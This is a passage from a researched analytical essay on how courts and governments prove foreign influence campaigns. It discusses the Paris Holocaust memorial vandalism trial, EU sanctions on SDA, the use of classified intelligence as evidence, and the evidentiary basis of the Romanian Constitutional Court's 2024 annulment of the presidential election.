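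The party offering internal documents must also authenticate them. The FBI agent stated only that investigators had obtained SDA's files lawfully. That was enough for a warrant, but a trial judge would want someone to explain where the files came from. South Korean prosecutors had this problem in their case against Won Sei-hoon, a former intelligence chief, over his agents' secret online campaign before the 2012 presidential election. In 2015 the Supreme Court sent the case back because two files listing agents' Twitter accounts were inadmissible. The files came from the email of an agent who would not confirm that he had written them. An appeal court convicted Won again in 2017.

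### The red hands trial in Paris

In a French case, investigators identified the operators through ordinary police work but got no confession about the sponsor. On the night of 13 May 2024, vandals stencilled 35 red hands on the Holocaust memorial in Paris. *First trial begins over alleged Russian dirty tricks campaign in France* (Suc, 2025) describes how security cameras led police to a hotel and then to a coach station, where three Bulgarians had taken the 6:35 coach. A fourth had made the bookings from Bulgaria.

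*Four Bulgarian nationals sentenced to prison for defacing Paris Holocaust Memorial* (Khatsenkova, 2025) reports that one of the men told the court he had painted the hands for €1,000, and that another admitted filming for €500. Both pointed to Mircho Angelov, who was on the run. KCSI's *Strategic vandalism* adds that Angelov and the ringleader, Nikolay Ivanov, had received instructions in Russian over Telegram from people investigators have not identified.

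France's domestic intelligence service blamed Russian intelligence. Viginum, the agency that monitors foreign interference online, found several thousand fake accounts on X exploiting the graffiti and a fake French news site called Artichoc. It linked both to the network behind Reliable Recent News. The American affidavit supports that connection, because an invented customer called "Artichocio" had used the same server as the customer who leased a new address for Reliable Recent News.

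Spreading news of an event is weak evidence of having ordered it. A network that looks for divisive stories about France would have spread the story of the red hands whoever painted them. According to eNCA's *France tries Bulgarians over defacing memorial in Russia-linked case*, Viginum said that "actors linked to Russia" had exploited the incident. Timing can make the evidence much stronger. After somebody painted blue Stars of David around Paris in autumn 2023, Viginum found that accounts in the same network had posted photographs of them about two days before genuine users did.

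On 31 October 2025 the court convicted all four men of aggravated vandalism and criminal conspiracy and sentenced them to between two and four years in prison. Neither offence required proof of a sponsor. France introduced tougher penalties for attacks on behalf of a foreign power only in July 2024, two months after the graffiti. The judge nevertheless called foreign interference "indisputable", according to Kyiv Post's *Four Bulgarian Nationals Jailed for Defacing Paris WW2 Memorial*, which also reports that a defence lawyer linked the crime to Russia's security service. The trial was a poor test of Russian involvement because both sides pointed to Moscow and no charge depended on it. A prosecutor who uses the 2024 law will have to prove that the defendant acted for a foreign power, and the defendant will have a strong reason to contest it.

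### EU sanctions listings

The Council of the EU can list people and entities for supporting Russian government policy, so it need not distinguish those who ran a campaign from those who sponsored it. On 16 November 2026 it listed 30 people and two entities, according to its *Russia's FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026). One of the entities was SDA, which the EU had first sanctioned in July 2023. The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026) reports that the Council listed SDA on the grounds that the Russian Presidential Administration funds, directs and supervises its projects.

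Of the 30 people, 24 worked for SDA. The Council accuses them of helping to develop and run campaigns aimed at Europe and Ukraine. The Insider (2026), an investigative outlet, noted that the listings followed its own reporting on the agency. Journalists can supply a staff list, but that only proves employment. The list would include both an accountant and the author of SDA's fake articles, and if the accountant went to court, the Council would need evidence of what the accountant did.

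When the accused is a public commentator, it is clear who spoke, but the link to the state is hard to prove. In September 2026 the Council sanctioned Xenia Fedorova, the former head of the French channel of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions media figure for Russian manipulation in war narratives* (2026) reports that the case against her rested partly on her later work for French outlets such as CNews. The Council has to show that she was taking part in Russian information manipulation, since a commentator can share Moscow's opinions without working for it. Her senior post at RT is much stronger evidence of that than her opinions are.

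EU judges do annul sanctions listings. In 2023 the General Court annulled the listing of Violetta Prigozhina, whose son Yevgeny had founded Russia's best-known troll farm, because a family tie was not enough to justify it. In September 2026 it annulled two decisions to keep the former Russian senator Oleg Tkach on a sanctions list (Meduza, *EU court overturns 2024 and 2025 sanctions decisions against former Russian senator*, 2026). In November the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the 2023 sanctions on the Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc (The Insider, *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc*, 2026). The Council had not listed any of the three for running fake accounts, so these cases are only a rough guide to how a challenge by an SDA employee would fare. Tkach and Plahotniuc remain under sanctions. A judgment annuls only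 the decisions the person challenged, and the Council can adopt new ones with better reasons.

### When a state is responsible

International law sets a stricter test for holding a state responsible for what private people do. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the Contra rebels. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' crimes, because there was no proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed them. The court confirmed the test in 2007. Under this test, Russian funding of SDA would not by itself make Russia responsible for the copied newspapers, but detailed instructions from a serving official such as Kiriyenko might. Governments often accuse each other publicly on less evidence, because an accusation is a political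 act that needs no court's approval. They can use cautious words such as "linked to", and they may withhold their best evidence to protect its source.

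## Classified intelligence as evidence

A government that wants a judge to convict someone, uphold a sanction or annul an election based on classified intelligence has to decide how much of it to disclose, and to whom.

Suppose a security service has two pieces of intelligence about the pension clips that the police do not have. One is a recording of a phone call in which a foreign official says the money for "the pension job" has reached "our friend at the agency". The other is a report from an informant in the official's office, who says the agency is the marketing firm behind the 400 accounts. The service tells ministers it has high confidence that the foreign government paid for the campaign. The firm's director says he has never taken foreign money.

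### What intelligence is for

The *Final Report* (2025) of Canada's Foreign Interference Commission, a public inquiry led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue, describes intelligence as information that agencies collect, process and narrow to meet decision-makers' needs. Hogue writes that it can be critical but also "unreliable, incomplete or simply wrong".

A witness in court testifies under oath, and the other side's lawyer can ask how the witness knows. Nobody outside an intelligence service can question its informant, who may want money, hold a grudge or be repeating office gossip. A recording preserves an official's exact words, but "our friend at the agency" could be somebody at another firm. Analysts then translate, summarise and combine such pieces, and a minister reading the finished report may not notice that the link to a specific firm depends on the informant alone.

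Services also work to a different threshold from courts, because they mainly exist to warn. If a missed threat does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, it makes sense to warn whenever the probability of the threat exceeds

F / (F + M).

If missing a threat is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, an intelligence service should warn when the probability of a threat reaches 10%. A criminal court considers a wrongful conviction the worse error. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and by the same formula that ratio puts the threshold for conviction at 10/11, or about 91%. A 40% chance that a foreign state is behind the accounts therefore justifies warning the candidate but not convicting the director.

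### Why "high confidence" is not a standard of proof

ICD 203, a 2015 directive, sets out two separate scales for American intelligence agencies. The likelihood scale runs from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", with "likely" meaning 55% to 80%. The confidence scale (low, moderate, high) describes how good the sources and reasoning behind a judgement are. The directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

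An analyst with excellent sources could have high confidence in the judgement that a foreign government *likely* paid a firm. "Likely" might mean a probability of 55%, which just passes the civil standard and falls well short of the criminal one.

The US agencies' public assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, released in January 2017, cautioned that high-confidence judgements "might be wrong". The CIA and FBI had high confidence in one of its main judgements, that Vladimir Putin tried to help Donald Trump's chances by discrediting Hillary Clinton, but the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. If a judge had treated "high confidence" as proof, the CIA's and FBI's assessments would have proved the claim and the National Security Agency's would not.

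In October 2002, US intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Much of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from a single defector, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence did not let American officers debrief until 2004. Inspectors found no stockpiles, and Curveball later admitted making up his story. When several agencies agree, a judge should ask whether they are relying on the same informant.

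More basically, confidence levels can't replace a standard of proof because an adjudicator applies the standard after hearing both sides, while the analyst has heard only one. If the director produced bank statements that accounted for every payment his firm received that year, the analyst's confidence level would not help a judge weigh them.

Intelligence can also come to sound more certain as people pass it on. In June 2024 a Canadian committee of parliamentarians with security clearance reported that some elected officials were "witting" or "semi-witting" participants in foreign interference. Hogue examined the same intelligence, together with raw reporting the committee had not seen. She concluded that some of the committee's findings were "more definitive than the underlying intelligence could support" and that some contained errors. She saw conduct that worried her but no evidence of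 "traitors" in Parliament.

### Whether adjudicators should use it

The argument for letting adjudicators use secret material has four premises:

1. A careful sponsor leaves no contract, payment or message that the police can obtain.
2. An intelligence service can sometimes see the sponsor anyway, by intercepting calls or recruiting somebody in the right office.
3. Telling the accused how the service knows would cost it the source, and could get an informant killed.
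4. If adjudicators ignore the material, the best-hidden sponsors will escape.

Sponsors can be hard to reach by ordinary means. After Canada's 2021 election, investigators for the Commissioner of Canada Elections found indications that Chinese officials had given impetus and direction to a campaign against the Conservative Party, but they could not gather enough evidence to support any element of the offence of undue foreign influence. Identifying a sponsor does not necessarily identify everyone else involved, though, and the recording in the pension case doesn't name the firm.

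Governments tend to exaggerate how much they have to hide. Hogue found that they could publish a great deal without harming national security, and several witnesses from the intelligence agencies readily agreed. Current and former officials of CSIS, Canada's security intelligence service, told her that the agency had habitually over-protected its material. Some of the danger of disclosure is real, though. Under Canadian law, the prosecution generally has to disclose any relevant intelligence that an agency gave the police, even if no prosecutor plans to use it, so the agency has a reason to tell the police nothing.

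The fear that hidden sponsors will escape matters only where the law requires proof of a sponsor. Neither the French 48-hour order nor the charges in the red hands trial required such proof. Secret evidence is most tempting under laws that punish work for a foreign power, which also carry the heaviest penalties.

The argument against relying on secret evidence is that evidence becomes more reliable when somebody with a reason to find errors can test it. The accused has the strongest reason, and often knows things nobody else does, such as where he was on the day of a call, but he can't test evidence he can't see. The judge can't fully do it for him, because the judge sees what the intelligence service has chosen and has no second account to compare it with. A finding based on secret material is therefore more likely to be wrong. Even if it is right, the state has punished somebody without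 letting him answer the evidence.

The claim that nobody else can test the material is the weakest step, because Hogue tested it. She saw almost all of it unredacted, questioned officials behind closed doors and found errors that the earlier committee had missed. However, she had lawyers, research staff and well over a year, and an election court may have a week. The unfairness also depends on how the adjudicator uses the material. Using a secret recording to send the director to prison is much more unfair than using it to authorize a police search of his office.

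### Procedures for secret material

Governments and courts have developed several compromises, and each would leave the director in a different position.

| Procedure | Who sees the recording and the informant's report | What the director can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | The adjudicator | Answer whatever the summary specifies |
| Closed hearing with a special advocate | The judge and a security-cleared lawyer | Brief the lawyer beforehand, but usually not afterwards |
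| US Classified Information Procedures Act | The judge, if the government asks to withhold them from the defence | Challenge everything the jury sees |
| *Kadi II* rule in EU sanctions cases | EU judges, if the authority hands them over | Answer the stated reasons, and have unsupported ones disregarded |
| Declassification | Everybody | Challenge whatever the government chose to publish |

### Unclassified summaries and the case of Han Dong

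A summary of classified evidence helps the director only if it is specific. If he is told only that his firm "received money from a foreign state", he can only deny it. If he is told that an official spoke on 3 March of a payment to an agency for a "pension job", he can produce his March bank statements and point out that other agencies in the city do political work. But the official might work out from the date which of his calls the intelligence service had recorded.

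About 80% of the documents that the Canadian government gave Hogue's inquiry were classified. Her staff made officials justify each redaction and negotiated public summaries of what they could not release. She put the remaining details in a secret supplement, which she says contradicts nothing in the public volumes.

One summary concerned Han Dong, a member of Parliament. News reports in 2023, apparently based on leaks, had claimed that he advised a Chinese diplomat to delay the release of Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, two Canadians China had detained. Dong denied it and left the Liberal caucus. According to the summary, which Global News quoted, Dong thought opposition parties would treat the two men's release as "an affirmation of the effectiveness of a hardline Canadian approach". A reader who already knew the allegation could easily take that as advice to delay the release.

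Dong had spoken in Mandarin, and the summary was based on an English report of the conversation, not a transcript. Hogue could not tell whether the summary was accurate. She could say that the classified material, which was more favorable to Dong than the public version, corroborated his denial, and that he had not suggested that China extend the detention.

In a submission to the Foreign Interference Commission, Dong's side complained that he received this summary one hour before he testified. An hour is too little time to find colleagues who might remember the conversation or to check a translation.

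The inquiry did not clear Dong of another allegation, that people close to Chinese officials bused in international students to support him at a party nomination meeting in 2019. Hogue's predecessor, a special rapporteur, had told a parliamentary committee of a "well-grounded suspicion" that irregularities at the meeting were tied to the Chinese consulate, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Hogue described the pre-election reporting as "not firmly substantiated" and said it was not her job to decide what had happened. Dong denies involvement in this too, and no adjudicator has ruled on it.

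### Closed hearings and special advocates

British courts can hear secret evidence in some immigration and civil cases without one party and their lawyers present. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, stays and argues for the excluded party. The advocate can talk freely with that party before seeing the secret evidence but normally needs permission afterwards.

In the pension case, the advocate could point out that the recording does not name the firm, and could ask for the informant's earlier reports to see how often he had been wrong. But the advocate could not ask the director whether he knew the official, or whether another agency had been boasting about the pension job, so even a good advocate might miss an innocent explanation that only the director could give.

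The European Court of Human Rights held in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) that foreigners Britain had detained as suspected terrorists must learn at least enough about the allegations to give their special advocates useful instructions. One detainee knew that the government relied on large sums moving through his bank account, but the evidence linking the money to terrorism stayed secret. The court found that he had not been able to challenge the allegations effectively.

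The director could end up in the same position if the judge tells him about a suspicious €80,000 payment but keeps secret everything that connects it to the foreign government. The payment itself may be innocent, and the connection is the part that matters. The judgment concerned detention, so a court might require less disclosure if the only penalty were a fine.

### The Classified Information Procedures Act and the Concord case

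In an American criminal trial, the government can't show the jury evidence that it hides from the defendant. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 addresses a separate issue, that the defence may be entitled to see secrets in the government's files. Prosecutors can ask the judge, privately and without the defence, for permission to hand over a substitute, such as a statement admitting the facts that the classified item would tend to prove, according to a 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judges considering such requests pay special attention to whether disclosure would reveal sources and methods, according to Counsel Stack's *United States of America v. Prakazrel Michel* (2022), an opinion in the prosecution of a musician over secret lobbying for foreign interests. If the defence needs an item and the government won't release it or an adequate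 substitute, the judge can dismiss the charge.

Suppose the service also has a report suggesting that "our friend" works at a different firm. The judge could make prosecutors admit that fact without revealing who reported it, which would help the director and keep the informant safe. But prosecutors would still need open evidence that a foreign government had paid the director, which the act does not supply.

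A shortage of unclassified evidence helped end the best-known American prosecution over a foreign influence campaign. In February 2018 the special counsel Robert Mueller charged the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, its founder Yevgeny Prigozhin and others over their activities around the 2016 election. People, not AI, ran the accounts. The indictment accused Prigozhin's company Concord Management and a sister firm of funding the agency through the bank accounts of about fourteen affiliates and labelling the payments as software support.

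Prosecutors probably never expected a Russian defendant to appear, but Concord sent American lawyers, who were entitled to see the government's evidence. Fortune (2019) reported that the lawyers received 4 million documents, 3.2 million of which the government marked as sensitive. Prosecutors later found that somebody had altered some of the non-sensitive documents and spread them online to discredit the investigations into Russian interference, according to emptywheel's *How the Concord Management Prosecution Fell Apart* (2020), a legal commentator's account based on the court filings.

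Concord was much less willing to produce documents of its own. In its motion to drop the case, the government recalled Concord's argument that the company would be better off if its lawyers never passed on the subpoenas. *Yevgeniy Prigozhin Wins His Asymmetric Legal War Against DOJ* (emptywheel, 2020) reproduces the motion at length.

Prosecutors moved to dismiss the charge against both Concord companies on 16 March 2020, weeks before the trial, and the judge granted the motion the same day. They said a "classification determination" had reduced the evidence they could use openly, so they had to choose between "a materially weaker case and the compromise of classified material". They also argued that a trial was pointless because Concord had no presence in the United States and would face no meaningful punishment if convicted.

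Some critics suspected the attorney general, William Barr, of sabotaging the case by having evidence classified. According to the blog emptywheel, a good-faith decision is more likely, partly because giving documents to Prigozhin's company had become riskier. The government put its detailed reasons in a classified addendum, so outsiders can't settle the question.

No jury heard the evidence, so neither the indictment nor the dismissal settled whether the accusation was true. The charges against Prigozhin and the agency's employees remained, and in February 2023 he said publicly that he had created the agency and run it for a long time.

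The case also exposed a gap in the act, which relies on the judge being able to control what happens to documents after the defence receives them. A judge can jail the director in the pension case for leaking if he is an ordinary businessman, but if his firm is a front for the foreign government, every document he receives may go straight to that government.

### TikTok v. Garland

American judges are also reluctant to use secret evidence in civil cases. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the platform or see it banned. The government defended the law partly with classified material that it showed the judges but not TikTok or its lawyers. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) and noted that it had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that secret evidence raised "obvious constitutional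 concerns". He suggested that Congress or the committee that oversees the federal court rules could consider a procedure for handling it.

The Court could decide the case without the classified material because the factual question was fairly easy. The government needed only a reasonable inference that China might collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users, not proof that it had, and the justices gave Congress considerable latitude in making that prediction. They also avoided ruling on whether the fear that China would covertly manipulate what Americans saw could justify the law, an argument much closer to the subject of influence campaigns.

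An adjudicator in the pension case would have to decide whether a foreign government had paid for particular clips. Deference to predictions would not help with that, and the public record might contain nothing about the payment.

### The Kadi II rule

EU judges reviewing sanctions have a way to handle evidence that an authority withholds from them. The leading case concerns Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze because a United Nations committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. In *Kadi II*, which set the "sufficiently solid" standard, the Court of Justice also held that the EU authority must give judges the information or evidence they need to check its reasons.

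If the authority can't or won't produce the evidence, the judges decide on what they have: the summary of reasons, the listed person's reply and the authority's answer to it. They must ignore any reason that this material does not support, according to a court press release reproduced in Carter-Ruck's *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi Press Release 18 July 2013* (2013). The judges tested each reason for listing Kadi against his reply and found that none had been substantiated. According to European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013), the European Commission had no evidence apart from the UN committee's summary, so it had not held any back.

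The judges may also receive secret material that the listed person can't see. They first check whether the security reasons for withholding it are genuine, then look for a compromise, such as giving him a summary. They must also consider how far his inability to respond reduces the value of the evidence. In the director's case, a recording that names his firm and an exact sum would lose little value, because few answers could explain it away. The recording of "our friend at the agency" would lose much more, because the obvious reply is that the friend was somebody else.

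Suppose that the Council of the EU puts a company director on a sanctions list because his firm ran 400 accounts for a foreign government. Login records prove that the firm ran the accounts. The evidence of the government's role is a recording and an informant's report, which an intelligence service won't let leave its building, so the judges disregard the claim about the government. Without a proven link to a foreign state, the listing fails, even if the service was right.

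That result is difficult for the Council, which depends on national services for its intelligence and can't order them to share it. But the alternative is to freeze a person's assets based on documents no judge has read. The rule also gives governments a reason to look for publishable evidence before they list someone, rather than after that person sues.

### Declassification and the Venice Commission's rule

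Declassification seems the fairest solution because the accused, the press and independent experts all see the same material, but the government chooses what to publish. It could release a recording that implicates one firm and withhold a report that points to another. It could also publish only a page of conclusions, without the intelligence service's reasons for them.

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election two days after the authorities published declassified intelligence. The Venice Commission was then asked for an urgent report, which it issued in January 2025. The Commission advised that a decision cancelling an election should "precisely indicate the violations and the evidence". It also advised that such a decision must not rest solely on classified intelligence, which may serve only as context, because nobody could otherwise verify the decision.

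The ban on relying "solely" on intelligence is weak on its own, because a court could satisfy it by adding one newspaper article to a secret file. Limiting intelligence to context is much stronger, because open evidence then has to prove each violation by itself. In the pension case, a secret assessment could help a judge understand why a foreign government would want the candidate to lose, but the judge would still need platform records, invoices or witnesses to find that somebody had broken campaign law.

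*Venice Commission*, by the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH, acknowledges that the commission's recommendations are not binding. Its headline goes too far in saying that the annulment "violated several democratic standards", because the commission declined to examine the facts of the Romanian case or the court's decision. It answered only the general question of when a court may cancel an election.

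Hurriedly declassifying a document satisfies the wording of the rule against classified evidence, but whether it satisfies the rule's purpose depends on what the document contains. If the government publishes a note stating that a "state actor" coordinated 400 accounts, people can read the claim but can't check it. If the government also published the accounts' login times, device identifiers and payments, people could check the claim, and an expert for the other side might find that half of the accounts belonged to real people.

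Checking intelligence also takes time. The Venice Commission wants candidates who would lose by an annulment to be able to submit arguments and evidence, even when a court acts on its own initiative. It accepts that complex disputes, such as those over campaign finance, may need longer deadlines than the usual few days. If a court annuls the vote on Friday because of an intelligence note from Wednesday, a candidate has two days to find an expert, write a reply and obtain platform data, which even a prosecutor may wait ten days to receive.

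## The annulled Romanian election of 2024

Romania's Constitutional Court worked to that timetable in December 2024, when it annulled a presidential election two days before the run-off.

### From the first round to the annulment

Călin Georgescu, an independent, came first on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. The result surprised the press because polls had given him far less, according to a Romanian translation of the European Court of Human Rights' decision in the case he later brought (*Jurisprudența Curții Europene a Drepturilor Omului*, 2025). Elena Lasconi, leader of the centre-right Save Romania Union, took the other place in the run-off, about 2,700 votes ahead of the Social Democratic prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

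Two defeated candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the result. The judges dismissed one request as unfounded and the other because it arrived after the deadline of midnight on 26 November. They also ordered a recount, and on 2 December they confirmed the result and scheduled the run-off for 8 December.

Meanwhile, on 28 November, President Klaus Iohannis had convened the Supreme Council of National Defence. In its press statement, the council referred to cyberattacks by state and non-state actors and complained that TikTok had given one candidate massive exposure and preferential treatment by failing to label his videos as a candidate's. It didn't name him, but everybody recognised Georgescu. The council asked prosecutors and election officials to clarify the matter urgently.

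The notes that Iohannis declassified on 4 December came from that meeting. On 6 December the nine judges opened a case on their own initiative, relied on the notes and annulled the election unanimously. Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the run-off, and the ruling cancelled their votes. The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr. 32* (2024), usually called Decision 32, has 23 numbered paragraphs and records no submissions from any candidate.

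### What the services alleged

The domestic intelligence service, the SRI, described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 and had done little until 11 November. The SRI also reported that one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu, and that there had been more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems.

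The Interior Ministry's internal protection directorate described a paid campaign in which more than 100 influencers posted videos under a slogan about balance and uprightness. It compared the campaign to "Brother for Brother", an operation in Ukraine before the Russian invasion of 2022. The foreign intelligence service mainly covered Russia's methods and hostility to Romania.

The judges had to turn this material into findings. Sorting it by the four claims shows how much they had to infer.

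| Claim | What the services alleged | What open records could support | What the judges concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Non-transparent use of AI, in the judges' summary of the notes | No named tool, item or user in the ruling | Nothing specific to AI |
| Coordination | 25,000 accounts that surged together, and influencers with a shared script | Public posts without election labels | One candidate benefited from "abusive" exploitation of algorithms |
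| Attribution | Payments by one TikTok user, and methods resembling a Russian operation | Georgescu's declaration that his campaign had spent nothing | He broke the campaign finance rules |
| Consequence | Massive, preferential exposure | The official result and earlier polls | The promotion distorted the voters' will |

The judges left out the cyberattacks, although the defence council had put them first in its statement. That was sensible, because an attack on a server affects the result only if it changes the count or keeps people from voting.

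### Did the court find that the campaign used AI?

Decision 32 refers to artificial intelligence three times, apart from citations of a Venice Commission declaration with the term in its title. Paragraph 11 reports the notes' allegation of non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". Paragraphs 15 and 16 state the general principles that candidates' use of AI bears on equality of opportunity and must be transparent. None of these references is a finding that AI was used in the election, though many summaries of the ruling give the impression that the court made one.

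When the judges turn to what one candidate did, they refer instead to the abuse of social media algorithms, unlabelled election material and a candidate who "manipulated digital technologies". They don't identify a synthetic video, a cloned voice, a chatbot or anyone who used one. The main allegations in the notes don't depend on AI either. Everything the services described could have been done by people with phones and a shared script, or with the automation software that sellers of fake likes have used for years.

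Some later accounts state the AI allegation more firmly than the ruling does. In the European Court's account, a candidate's manipulative use of AI created an obvious inequality. *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025), a summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, reports a finding that "improper use" of AI had seriously affected the election. The Romanian Presidency's restatement of the grounds, in November 2026, mentions digital technologies and algorithms but not AI. A lawyer who cites Romania as the first election annulled over AI is therefore relying on summaries rather than on the ruling, in which the judges listed AI among the allegations but decided the case on other facts.

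TikTok's ranking algorithm does use machine learning, but it sorted every candidate's videos, so its use distinguishes nobody.

The judges also conflated two accusations about the algorithm: that an operator manipulated it with fake likes, and that TikTok treated Georgescu better than his rivals. Proving the first would require records of who clicked on what, while proving the second would require comparing how TikTok labelled and restricted different candidates' posts. If TikTok merely forgot to label his account, he gained an advantage without manipulating anything.

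### TikTok's two numbers

TikTok held the records that could have been used to test the SRI's account. In December 2024 it told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. It later disclosed that it had removed 27,217 accounts run through a business that sells fake likes, followers and comments.

The closeness of the two figures suggests that the SRI was right, but they may describe different things. TikTok's denial concerned a network associated with the campaign, whereas a provider of fake engagement works for whoever pays, including a fan or an opponent who wants to embarrass a candidate. An expert couldn't tell which was the case from the count alone, and would need to compare the SRI's list of accounts with TikTok's list of removals. If 24,000 accounts were on both, the coordination claim would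 be close to proved. If only a few hundred were, the SRI had found something else or had miscounted.

Accounts that liked Georgescu's videos in mid-November could have influenced the ranking before the vote, but accounts that became active in December could not. The effect of 27,217 accounts could also be large or trivial, depending on how many views they generated. A bought account with no followers does little unless its clicks push a video into other people's feeds.

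The Commission ordered TikTok on 5 December 2024, before the annulment, to preserve data relating to risks to elections in the EU. On 17 December it opened a formal case under the Digital Services Act over whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks from paid political content and from its recommender system, including coordinated manipulation. The case will not settle whether Georgescu's campaign operated the accounts.

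In February 2026 the House Judiciary Committee's staff report on European "censorship" published parts of TikTok's replies to the Commission. The staff presented them as evidence that the case for annulment had lacked substance. The Commission dismissed the report's censorship allegations as unfounded. TikTok's first denial is weak evidence that there was nothing to find, given its conflict of interest and its later disclosure.

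Neither the committee staff nor the Romanian judges had the underlying logs.

### Who paid for the promotion

Most of the public argument has been about Russia. The Interior Ministry compared the Romanian campaign with "Brother for Brother" because in both, somebody hired many small influencers through a marketing platform and gave them a neutral-sounding script. Advertisers use the same method. If it is almost as common in ordinary marketing as in Russian operations, finding it in Romania barely changes the odds that Russia was responsible.

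Later reporting supported that caution. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced payments for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a pro-European party in the governing coalition whose own candidate had finished fifth. The party acknowledged hiring a communications firm but denied paying to promote Georgescu. The influencers' script described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, and comments under the videos steered viewers towards Georgescu.

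If the report is right, the campaign that an intelligence note likened to a Russian operation had a Romanian sponsor who supported a candidate other than Georgescu. That would not explain how the campaign came to benefit him. Someone may have hijacked the videos with organised comments, or Georgescu's supporters may simply have thought the description in them suited him. The payment trail also does not show who controlled the 25,000 accounts.

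The court found that Georgescu had broken campaign finance law. He had declared spending of zero lei, which the judges contrasted with the notes and with the common knowledge that campaigns cost money. There is good evidence that somebody spent money on promoting him. But whether he had to declare it depends on whether he or his team had arranged, accepted or at least known about the spending. The judges did not discuss this, which weakens their finding.

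The Venice Commission raised the same difficulty seven weeks later. Social media users generate the content themselves, so a judge has to decide how to attribute their support to a candidate's campaign. Online success does not in itself breach spending rules. Support funded by a rival party would be an extreme example of the attribution problem, because no candidate could sensibly declare that money as his own.

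The $381,000 in payments is a better lead. TikTok users can send creators "gifts" that convert into money, and in March 2025 prosecutors arrested the user who made the payments, Bogdan Peșchir, on suspicion of bribing voters. He denied the accusation. Even a conviction would leave open whether Georgescu or a foreign state was behind the payments.

Prosecutors have charged Georgescu, mainly over other conduct. In July 2025 they sent him to trial for promoting fascist ideas. In September 2025 they indicted him with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and others over an alleged plan to provoke violence in Bucharest after the annulment. Georgescu denies wrongdoing. When the prosecutor general announced the second indictment, he also described Russian disinformation aimed at Romania, but a conviction on those charges would not establish who paid for videos in November.

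Decision 32 doesn't name a foreign state and says in general terms that elections must be free from interference by state or non-state entities. The Venice Commission still thought the decision had also identified an attack on Romania's sovereignty, because the court relied partly on the foreign intelligence service and referred to sovereignty. President Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun, rejects that reading. On 27 November 2026 he said that the court had annulled the election because of opaque funding, opaque promotion and the abuse of social networks, not Russian influence (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). His reading fits the text better, and it means that whether Russian sponsorship can be proved doesn't affect the strength of the stated grounds.

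### Whether the promotion changed the outcome

European guidelines allow a court to annul an election when irregularities "may have affected the outcome". The Venice Commission found that countries apply different standards of proof to this question. In Austria, a court can annul an election if someone broke a rule meant to prevent manipulation and the breach could have influenced the result, even without evidence of manipulation. Germany's constitutional court requires a concrete and not entirely remote possibility that the irregularity affected the result. In 2022, Mexico's electoral tribunal required full proof of serious, widespread violations, and upheld an election in which two officials had improperly joined campaign events.

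The Commission listed Romania and Norway among the countries where the judge must find it more likely than not that irregularities affected the result. Decision 32 does not state a standard.

The judges could have used the vote totals to work out how large an effect the promotion needed to have to change the result. Romanian electoral law allows annulment for fraud that could change which candidates reach the run-off, or their order. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. To show that Georgescu would have missed the run-off without the promotion, an investigator would have to attribute roughly one in six of his 2.1 million votes to it. Lasconi's lead over Ciolacu for second place was much smaller, at about 0.03% of all valid votes.

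Suppose the unlawful promotion reached three million voters and persuaded 1% of them, or 30,000 people, to choose Georgescu. He would still have come first without it. But if 16,500 of them would otherwise have voted for Ciolacu and 13,500 for Lasconi, Ciolacu would have gained 3,000 more votes than Lasconi and taken her place in the run-off. Georgescu would have missed the run-off without the promotion only if it had persuaded nearly 12% of the people it reached.

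A small effect was therefore enough to make the outcome uncertain. This is the best argument for the annulment on the consequence claim, but the judges did not make it. The argument could also justify annulments over minor errors, since with a gap of 2,700 votes, a misprinted ballot in one county might meet the same test. The Venice Commission tries to prevent this by requiring that violations be significant and raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. On the small-margin argument, Lasconi, whom nobody accused of anything, lost the most from the annulment.

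The judges reasoned from exposure instead of counting votes. They wrote that one candidate's greater visibility had reduced his rivals' visibility in direct proportion. That would follow if people watched a fixed number of political videos. But viewers who saw Georgescu might otherwise have watched football or cooking, in which case his rivals lost little or no visibility.

According to *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* (Rachieru, 2026), the Presidency holds that the court doesn't have to quantify a campaign's impact "sociologically" and need only establish that the election was significantly distorted. The Presidency also considers the effect evident, since a candidate polling at 3% two weeks before the vote won 23%.

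The Venice Commission agrees that requiring proof of an actual effect would set too high a hurdle, and it accepts that campaign violations can't be converted into votes as easily as lost ballots can. But it concludes that because the effect is hard to quantify, the judge has to be especially open about the method. A court that acts on its own initiative has no applicant to carry the burden of proof, so it must itself explain why it is convinced.

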